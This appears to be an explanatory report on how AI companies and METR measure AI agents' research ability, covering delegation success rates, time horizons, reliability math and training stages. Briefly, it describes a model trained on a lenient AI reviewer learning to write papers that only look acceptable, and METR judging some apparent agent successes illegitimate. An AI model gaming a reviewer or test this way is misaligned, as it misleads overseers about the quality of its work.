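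The shadow evaluations tested models from only a short period, so they can't show whether judgment is catching up. But they raise the possibility that AI reviewers could supply the missing feedback. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reviewer that could reliably recognize good research might allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, and the experts agreed with its verdict. But with only two papers, both bad, the evaluations couldn't show whether it would also reject good ones. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A model trained to satisfy such a lenient reviewer could learn to write papers that look acceptable without doing better research.

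Repeating the same judgment tests on later models would help distinguish between the two explanations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If those agents abandon weak approaches sooner and earn better grades, the case for a lag will be stronger. If they improve only at the engineering, that would point to a lack of suitable feedback. This may take a while because each evaluation needs an unpublished paper and days of its authors' time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's November report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

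## What AI companies' researchers hand to agents, and how often it succeeds

Task suites contain only work that test builders know how to score, whereas researchers at a company can hand an agent whatever they want done. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published figures on this delegated work. OpenAI, whose figures are the most detailed, released a first report on September 6 and a second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on November 18.

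The median person in OpenAI's research department used Codex, the company's agent software, 56 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, by OpenAI's count of the tokens its agents produced. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the daily figures for October as $2,400 for the median researcher and $23,000 for one at the 90th percentile. Some of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

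In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. The August figure measures running time, though Fortune (2026) described it as "more than three days of research output". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours per human workday, many of them at the same time. Hours an agent spends without making progress count as much toward this total as hours spent finding a serious bug.

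### How OpenAI scores a working session

Researchers' everyday requests don't come with scoring programs, so OpenAI uses an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts and grades the sessions afterward. The classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and uses that estimate to assign the session to a difficulty band, such as two to four hours. It also judges whether the task succeeded and whether the researcher had to step in. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, and its September graph of success rates omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

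Suppose a researcher asks an agent why the same evaluation gives different scores on two clusters, and the classifier rates the task as three hours' work for a person. The agent blames a difference in software versions. The researcher replies that both clusters run the same version, and the agent finds that one of them cuts long answers short. If that is the cause, the session is a success with one intervention. It counts toward the success rates in the September report but not in the November report.

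The method has weak points. Nobody times a person on these tasks, so an AI system estimates how long each would take one. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes many open-ended tasks, because their success is hardest to judge. If agents do worse on those tasks, the measured success rate is too high. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and it changed its method between the two reports, so their rates can't be compared directly.

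### Success without help

The November report gives these success rates for tasks without intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's logistic curve to these rates, two for each month, gives rough time horizons. The calculation treats each band as a single task length near its middle, about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR found on its test suites.

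The rates also vary widely by task. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of sessions spent monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of sessions spent writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). One likely reason is that an agent can monitor a training run by repeatedly checking a few familiar measurements, while serving code has to work with a large existing system, where a change that makes one part faster can break another.

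Udinmwen (2026) summarizes the report in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and describes the agents as failing 75% of inference coding tasks. That overstates the failures, because the 75% includes tasks that agents finished after a researcher stepped in. The 79% for monitoring may also be less useful than it looks, because a missed problem can waste days of computing.

### What researchers still do themselves

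Agents often need help with the longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once during most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Including these assisted successes therefore more than doubles the success rate. An intervention can be a one-line correction or a new approach, so counting interventions gives only a rough idea of how much work the researcher did.

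OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research work. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Measuring by tokens understates the importance of planning, because a decision to drop a research direction may take one sentence while the code to test it takes thousands of lines. Still, the small share fits OpenAI's account that people set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

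The interviews in the November report suggest this may be starting to change. Researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the report sampled, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the models.

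OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The median researcher said they would also give up 30% of the team's computing power. The questions were hypothetical.

### The "automated research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It announced in its September report that it had reached the goal. By its definition, such an intern works "under human direction" and "can carry out well-defined research tasks", some of them long enough to keep an experienced researcher busy for several days.

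Two parts of this definition are fairly easy to meet. "Well-defined" excludes most work that requires research judgment, and "under human direction" allows a researcher to correct the agent along the way. The target sounded more demanding six months earlier, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern. Human interns also need correcting, though, so frequent interventions don't show that the claim is wrong.

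The length of the tasks is harder to check, because the success rates cover only tasks of up to eight hours. Extending the fitted October curve to 24 hours, or three working days, gives a success rate of about 17% without human help. This figure is a guess, because 24 hours is well beyond the data, and the rate with human help would be higher.

OpenAI's claim to have met its goal is plausible if "can carry out" means that agents sometimes finish a task that takes several days, with some guidance. But the published rates don't support the claim if the phrase means that a researcher can hand over such a task and expect to get it back done. OpenAI also wrote the definition and did the measuring. Gear Live (2026) adds that the figures show how heavily researchers use agents, not whether the science improved.

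### Anthropic's index of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, including work that people wouldn't describe as a delegated task. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" is a 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, so a person still supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. None of the measured work reached a 5, according to IT之家. More than 90% reached at least the level at which AI "collaborates", so on roughly two-thirds of the work, Claude did a substantial part while people stayed in charge.

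*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the risk as a shift to a stage where AI leads by making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The index doesn't show that this has happened, because Claude can lead many data pipeline repairs without having any say in what the company studies.

The index weights each task by the working time it takes people. For example, a team might spend 60 hours a week designing experiments, 25 writing evaluation code and 15 repairing pipelines. If Claude leads only the repairs, it leads one of the three tasks but only 15% of the work. Without the weighting, Anthropic could raise the index by listing many small chores as separate tasks.

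A task also counts toward the index only when its rating reaches 4, so the increase from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much. If many tasks were rated just below 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to 4 by August.

One set of Claude models researched how staff carry out each task and how much AI contributes, and separate Claude models then assigned the ratings. Using separate graders guards against a model approving its own notes, but models from the same family may make the same mistakes. If the graders overrate every month equally, the 26% is too high but the increase is still real. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal data, which would allow them to check the ratings.

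A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected to this kind of measure because access to AI changes what work a company does. For example, researchers might ask agents to run hundreds of minor experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand. Claude's share of the work could then rise even if it took over nothing that people used to do, depending on how the company assigns human time to such experiments.

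Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that agents lead, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on delegated tasks. Agents might succeed at 90% of delegated tasks and still lead only 5% of a company's work if its researchers delegate little. Anthropic's success rate on its hardest open-ended tasks comes closer to OpenAI's measure, because a session counts as a success only if it needed no corrections. That rate rose 50 percentage points to 76% in May 2026, according to gentic.news. But the two companies choose and sort their tasks differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that Claude is the better research agent.

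### Google's figures and Naam's comparison

Google reported how its agents do on real internal work in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on October 13, 2026. Naam used this card and OpenAI's November report to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. His argument runs as follows:

1. The companies' records measure what a time horizon is supposed to measure, namely how long a task can be before agents no longer complete it at a given success rate.
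2. At an 80% success rate, the horizons in these records are very short. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.
3. The same models would have far longer 80% horizons on METR's test suite. Naam's estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, or a little over six hours in both cases.
4. Benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messy. The records are therefore the better guide to what agents can do.
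5. The gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

Naam also compares OpenAI's and Google's figures with the best model available from any company on September 1. He puts that model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's records with test results for the same models.

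Naam inferred the test horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and he considers the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure for this. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 by 90% on the index and by 40% on METR's horizon. A conversion between the two can therefore become less accurate over time, but to produce a factor of 33 it would have to be off by about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

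Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test that supports Naam's view of benchmarks. In November, Epoch gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the ECI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The result shows that a model can lead the ECI and still fall short at ordinary research work, though it doesn't show by how much.

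Anthropic may be further ahead than OpenAI and Google, in which case the forecasts might fit it even though they don't fit the other two. That wouldn't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models at work with OpenAI's models on tests. But it would limit how far Naam's conclusion applies across the industry, since he uses almost no data from Anthropic. METR examined the company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as evidence of a very large effect. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use the assessment to work out how long a task Claude can handle there. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

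### What else could explain a factor of 33

Part of the gap may come from how well people know the code. METR times newcomers to it, whereas OpenAI's classifier may estimate how long a colleague who knows the company's systems would take. If so, and if newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long, as in Kwa and colleagues' comparison, a task the classifier estimates at 12 minutes would take METR's contractors between one and three and a half hours. The ratio would then fall from 33 to between 2 and 7.

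Both sets of numbers could then be roughly right. Naam's practical point would still hold, because a company deciding what to delegate cares how long its own staff would take.

Using an 80% success rate instead of 50% also widens the gap. In the curve fitted to OpenAI's October rates, the 50% horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes, but the 80% horizon is only about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. OpenAI's 80% horizon is thus about an eighth of its 50% horizon, whereas METR's 80% horizons were about a fifth of its 50% horizons. If the same models' 80% horizon on tests is 6.6 hours, METR's ratio would put their 50% horizon on tests at around 33 hours. That is about 15 times OpenAI's 50% horizon, still a very large gap but less than half of Naam's ratio.

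The 80% figure also makes progress look slower. On the same fitted curves, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, while its 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times. Both 80% figures come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, so they are much less certain than the 50% figures.

Errors in the estimated times may be one cause of a flat curve. If the classifier puts some one-hour tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band and some day-long tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, the success rates of the two bands move closer together. The curve then falls less steeply with task length, and the 80% horizon shrinks even though the agents are no worse. Naam still has a good reason for using 80%, since few people would leave an agent alone with work that it fails half the time.

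### Impossible and vague requests

Naam also considers the reply that some requests are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to get an unworkable idea to work. METR removes or repairs tasks it finds broken, but nobody does this for a company's daily requests.

A small share of impossible requests can greatly reduce an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on possible tasks, and that 15% of requests of every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. By METR's formula, it does this only on tasks of up to seven and a half minutes. The impossible requests therefore reduce its 80% horizon by 75%, but its 50% horizon by only 30%, to 84 minutes. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon,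 however well it did on the rest.

Vague requests have a milder effect. A test task comes with a description of the intended result, but a researcher may ask for "a cleaner version of this plot" and only work out what that means after seeing the first attempt. If the researcher then asks for changes, the session may count as needing an intervention, although a human colleague would probably have needed a second round too.

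How much of the gap this explains depends on how many such requests there are. OpenAI could estimate the number by having experienced researchers try a sample of the failed requests. Some of the failures would still count against the agents, because a good colleague often works out that a request is impossible and explains why, which saves the researcher from trying it again.

### When researchers change what they delegate

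Researchers adjust their requests to what agents can do. When a new model is better, they may give it work they would have done themselves a few months earlier. They may also learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them. Either change affects the success rate, even among tasks in the same length band.

In this invented example, a team delegates 100 tasks a month, each of which would take a person two to four hours. Some are routine and the rest are hard.

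| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 tasks, 60% succeed | 40 tasks, 10% succeed | 40% |
| Better model, harder requests | 20 tasks, 75% succeed | 80 tasks, 30% succeed | 39% |
| Same model, easier requests | 90 tasks, 60% succeed | 10 tasks, 10% succeed | 55% |

The better model succeeds much more often on both kinds of task, but the overall success rate falls by one point because the team now gives it mostly hard ones. With the original mix of tasks, its rate would have been 57%. In the last row, the model hasn't changed, but the rate rises by 15 points because the team has stopped giving it most of the hard tasks.

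If OpenAI's researchers resemble the team in the second row, the company's figures understate progress, and Naam's slow growth from June to October could partly reflect researchers giving agents more ambitious tasks. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Outside the company, 26% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request by May 2026 that would take a person more than eight hours, according to SmarterX. That doesn't show that their typical requests have become harder, though.

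Other evidence points toward the third row. Monitoring training runs was among the kinds of work that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August. If 10 of every 100 tasks changed from writing serving code (25% success) to monitoring (79% success), overall success would rise by about five percentage points without any improvement in the model.

Such a shift probably can't explain the whole increase from 23% to 46%. Even with two kinds of work as different as these, 43 of every 100 tasks would have to move from one kind to the other to produce it. Researchers could also have become better at choosing or describing tasks of the same kind, which the categories wouldn't show. The agents probably did improve, but OpenAI's figures can't show by how much.

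A company could measure the improvement directly by saving a sample of old requests, with the code and data they referred to, and giving each new model the same sample. Anthropic's CoBench works roughly this way, but it contains only problems that engineers went on to solve, so it leaves out the impossible requests that are part of real work.

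## Why small gains in reliability bring longer tasks within reach

A research task usually takes many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If an agent preparing a dataset misreads a column in the third step, the dataset may be useless even if every later step is right. The length of task an agent can finish therefore depends heavily on how often it makes such mistakes. When mistakes are already rare, making them slightly rarer can let the agent finish much longer tasks.

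### A task as a chain of steps

In the simplest model, a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself n times:

chance of success = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To find the length at which its chances are even, set p^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

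n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Steps done correctly | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Halving a model's failure rate per step about doubles the length of the tasks it can complete with the same overall chance of success. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes those tasks about ten times as long because the failure rate falls by a factor of ten.

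*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and concludes that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. To have a 50% chance of completing a 64-step task, an agent must get 98.92% of steps right, rising to 99.46% for 128 steps, 99.73% for 256 and 99.86% for 512. Each doubling of task length requires about half the accuracy gain of the previous one, so a graph of accuracy per step would seem to level off while task length kept doubling.

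Researchers also tested models on a long but very simple job. The model receives a list of words, each with a number attached, and must add up the numbers for the words it is then given. The longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each model's accuracy was constant, these lengths correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step, which a test of single steps would hardly have told apart.

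### Ord's half-life

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured their length by how long they would take a person. He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of that working time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive material decays, and its 50% time horizon (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time) is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

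Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when someone demands a higher success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have these other horizons:

- 80% success: 3 hours 52 minutes
- 90% success: 1 hour 49 minutes
- 99% success: 10 minutes
- 99.9% success: 1 minute

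Beyond 90%, each additional nine of reliability required (99%, then 99.9%) cuts the horizon to about a tenth, so models need about 3.3 doublings to regain the same horizon. Ord calculated that this would take about two years per nine if horizons doubled every seven months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take about one year.

### The model against METR's measurements

If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes both figures for recent models from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, after METR had corrected an error in its curve fitting:

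| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Every ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is above 3.1, the value a constant failure rate would produce. At a constant failure rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times what METR measured. The ratio was already between four and six for the older models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the published version of Kwa and colleagues' paper.

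The individual ratios are uncertain because the horizons have wide confidence intervals, and measurement errors may also have raised the ratios. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Counting such runs as successes flattens the curve and lengthens the 50% horizon more than the 80% one. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. But the constant-rate model's predictions are off in the same direction for all six AI models, so it is probably too simple.

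### Safer agents or a mixture of tasks

Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has a second adjustable number, k, which describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was around 0.6 for AI models and below 1 for every one of them. A k of 0.6 makes the 50% horizon 6.6 times the 80% horizon, which is well within the range of the table.

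The difference is large at high reliability. With a k of 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of 37 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under a constant failure rate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Ord interprets the result as showing that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. That could happen if, for example, most failures came from misunderstanding the instructions at the start. But the same curve can arise even if the failure rate is constant within every task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 24 hours. The agent's 50% horizon is then just over two hours and its 80% horizon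 is about 21 minutes, a ratio of nearly six. Failures on hard tasks quickly bring the success rate below 80%. Among longer tasks, almost all the successes are on easy ones, so the rate falls more slowly.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could exactly produce a curve of METR's type if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. All six models in the table meet this condition. A failure rate that rises during each task could also produce the same curves, so we can't tell from the horizon curve which explanation is right.

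On many tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, which is strong evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, one two-hour task may use a popular software library, while another depends on a file format the model has hardly ever seen.

Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how failure rates change during a task and found no evidence that they fall. In the main analysis of METR's newer suite, the rate appeared to rise for nine of the ten leading models. When the analysis used only tasks on which METR had timed people, there was no evidence of a rise for any of the ten.

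The estimate also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a separate one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption by giving a small model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A model's accuracy per step can therefore depend on how much else the task contains.

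### Repairing mistakes

In the chain model, any wrong step makes the whole task fail, but an agent can often read an error message and try again. Its chance of success then depends on how many mistakes it leaves uncorrected. An agent that gets 2% of steps wrong and repairs none of them has an even chance of completing a 34-step task. If it repairs half of its mistakes, it has the same chance on a 69-step task, and if it repairs 90%, on a 346-step task. Repairing 95% instead of 90% doubles that length, even though the agent still gets 2% of steps wrong.

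According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, models seem able to complete longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The METR researchers compared transcripts of failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with runs by a later model. The later model adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action.

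Repairing mistakes doesn't by itself explain the high ratios in METR's data. An agent that repaired the same share of its mistakes on every task would have a lower but still constant failure rate. Both horizons would grow by the same factor, and the ratio would stay at 3.1. Repair raises the ratio if it works much better on some tasks than on others, for instance on those that come with good tests. This is another reason tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

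Uncorrected mistakes can also lead a model to make more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier work and measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as they inserted more wrong answers, even in larger models, but not in models trained to reason before answering.

People may be better than agents at correcting earlier errors. In METR's 2025 data, people's success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict less than 1%. Ord suggests this explanation but notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker people could produce the same pattern.

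Checking the work partway through can help as much as a better model. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that divides into four equal parts. Under the constant-rate model, it completes each part 84% of the time. If someone can reliably check each part and the agent may redo a failed part once, its chance of completing the task rises to 90%. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent that fails a part once is likely to fail it again. The gain also depends on a reliable check, which is easy to get for a data-processing script but hard for a research plan.

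### From a longer horizon to a wider range

The number of tasks that become automatable when the horizon doubles depends on how many tasks are longer than the old horizon but shorter than the new one. Suppose the lengths of a research group's tasks follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve when plotted in doublings, with a median of two hours and a standard deviation of two doublings. About two-thirds of the tasks then take between 30 minutes and eight hours. Suppose also that agents can do every task shorter than their horizon and no longer ones.

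For a horizon of H hours, let z = log2(H/2) / 2, the distance from the median in standard deviations. The share of tasks within reach is Φ(z), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value. The share of working time within reach is Φ(z − 2 ln 2), or roughly Φ(z − 1.39). The share of working time is smaller because a 16-hour task counts as one task but takes as much time as 16 one-hour tasks.

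| Horizon | Share of tasks | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16% | 1% |
| 1 hour | 31% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 8% |
| 4 hours | 69% | 19% |
| 8 hours | 84% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 93% | 55% |
| 32 hours | 98% | 73% |

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the share of tasks within it grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. It grows fastest when the horizon is around the median task length of two hours. The share of working time follows the same pattern, but grows fastest when the horizon is around 14 hours, because tasks longer than that take up half of the group's time. When the horizon rises from 8 to 16 hours, growth in the share of tasks is already slowing, with a gain of nine percentage points, while the share of working time is growing at its fastest, with a gain of about 20.

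The share of work an agent can take on also depends on the success rate the group requires. In the recent models METR has measured, the 50% horizon is typically six times the 80% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of 80 minutes. If the group requires 80% success instead of 50%, the agent's share falls from 84% to 38% of tasks and from 35% to 5% of working time.

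Growth would be less smooth if difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so a small improvement could bring that whole range within a model's reach. In the invented group, the share of tasks the model can do would then jump from almost nothing to 16%. A similar flat stretch among longer tasks would bring a much larger share within reach at once.

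### Tasks that reliability doesn't unlock

Some tasks include a step that an agent can't do, however careful it is. For example, it can't find out why last month's training run failed if nobody kept the logs, and it can't restart a cluster it has no permission to use. In the chain model, p is zero for that step, so the chance of completing the task is zero however reliable the agent is at the other steps.

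Such tasks limit the range. If they make up a fifth of tasks at every length, an eight-hour horizon covers 67% of the invented group's tasks instead of 84%, and no horizon covers more than 80%. The maximum share of working time covered is lower if the blocked tasks are mostly long. Suppose half of the tasks longer than eight hours are blocked, and none of the shorter ones are. An unlimited horizon would then cover 92% of the tasks but only about 67% of the working time.

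People can remove some of these obstacles without a better model, by saving logs or granting access. An agent may also learn to ask a colleague for what it lacks, though *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the models METR studied in 2025 struggled when they had to seek out relevant information or got no clear feedback.

Gains in reliability help less with tasks that need research judgment, because a poor choice at the start can make the result worthless even if every later step is right. The agents in the shadow evaluations settled on weak approaches, and making fewer coding errors would only have given them more accurate results for those approaches.

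## What makes each generation more capable at research tasks

A model may do better than its predecessor because its developers used more computation and better text in pretraining, or gave it more practice on tasks with checkable results. It may also have better software around it or more time to work, which falling prices make more affordable. Companies usually change several of these at once, so comparing two generations rarely shows how much each change contributed. The most useful evidence comes from cases where one factor changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

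### Pretraining

To predict the next token of a training script, a model must learn how such scripts are structured and which commands a software library offers. With more computation, developers can train a larger network on more text, which lowers the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

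In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of several of the company's models on internal code that they had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

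Most of the recent improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss came within a few months. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also reports Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement, but doubts it. OpenAI does acknowledge that it has little unseen code to test on.

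Developers also improve the text and the training method, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computation, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used far less computation than a leading model does, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

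### Practice on tasks that a program can check

A coding task for reinforcement learning consists of some starting code, an instruction and a set of tests. Each of the model's attempts earns a reward, such as 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives a common formula for turning rewards into a training signal, called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

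The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failed attempts, in proportion to these advantages.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the current model solves only some of the time. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system for training agents to operate a computer. The system keeps a running success rate for each task and concentrates on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

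Research engineering supplies many suitable tasks. Tests can check whether code works, timing it can show whether it runs faster, and a small training run can show within minutes whether a change lowers the loss. Developers can also make new tasks from bugs their engineers have already fixed.

Three OpenAI models provide the best evidence of how much these later stages contribute. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives o3 a score of 149 at roughly the same loss. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend in Anthropic's models at 29 points a year. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to about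 nine months of progress.

Reinforcement learning may not account for all 22 points. The two later models also reason at length before answering, which takes more computation for each answer. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, summarizes a podcast discussion in which Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that developers underestimate mid-training, a stage that trains the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. In his view, mid-training takes the model 80% of the way to the final result.

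Millidge also explained why the last stage works so well. A model that learns by imitating examples has to match every token, including many that don't matter. In reinforcement learning, it receives only whether its answer was right, which is the information that matters. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a model-training platform, added that reinforcement learning updates change the model's weights very little, which protects its general abilities but limits how much new knowledge it can gain.

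This fits the view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most other methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. A model that knows almost nothing about a programming language will rarely succeed at tasks in it, so it will get few rewards to learn from.

### More computation while the model works

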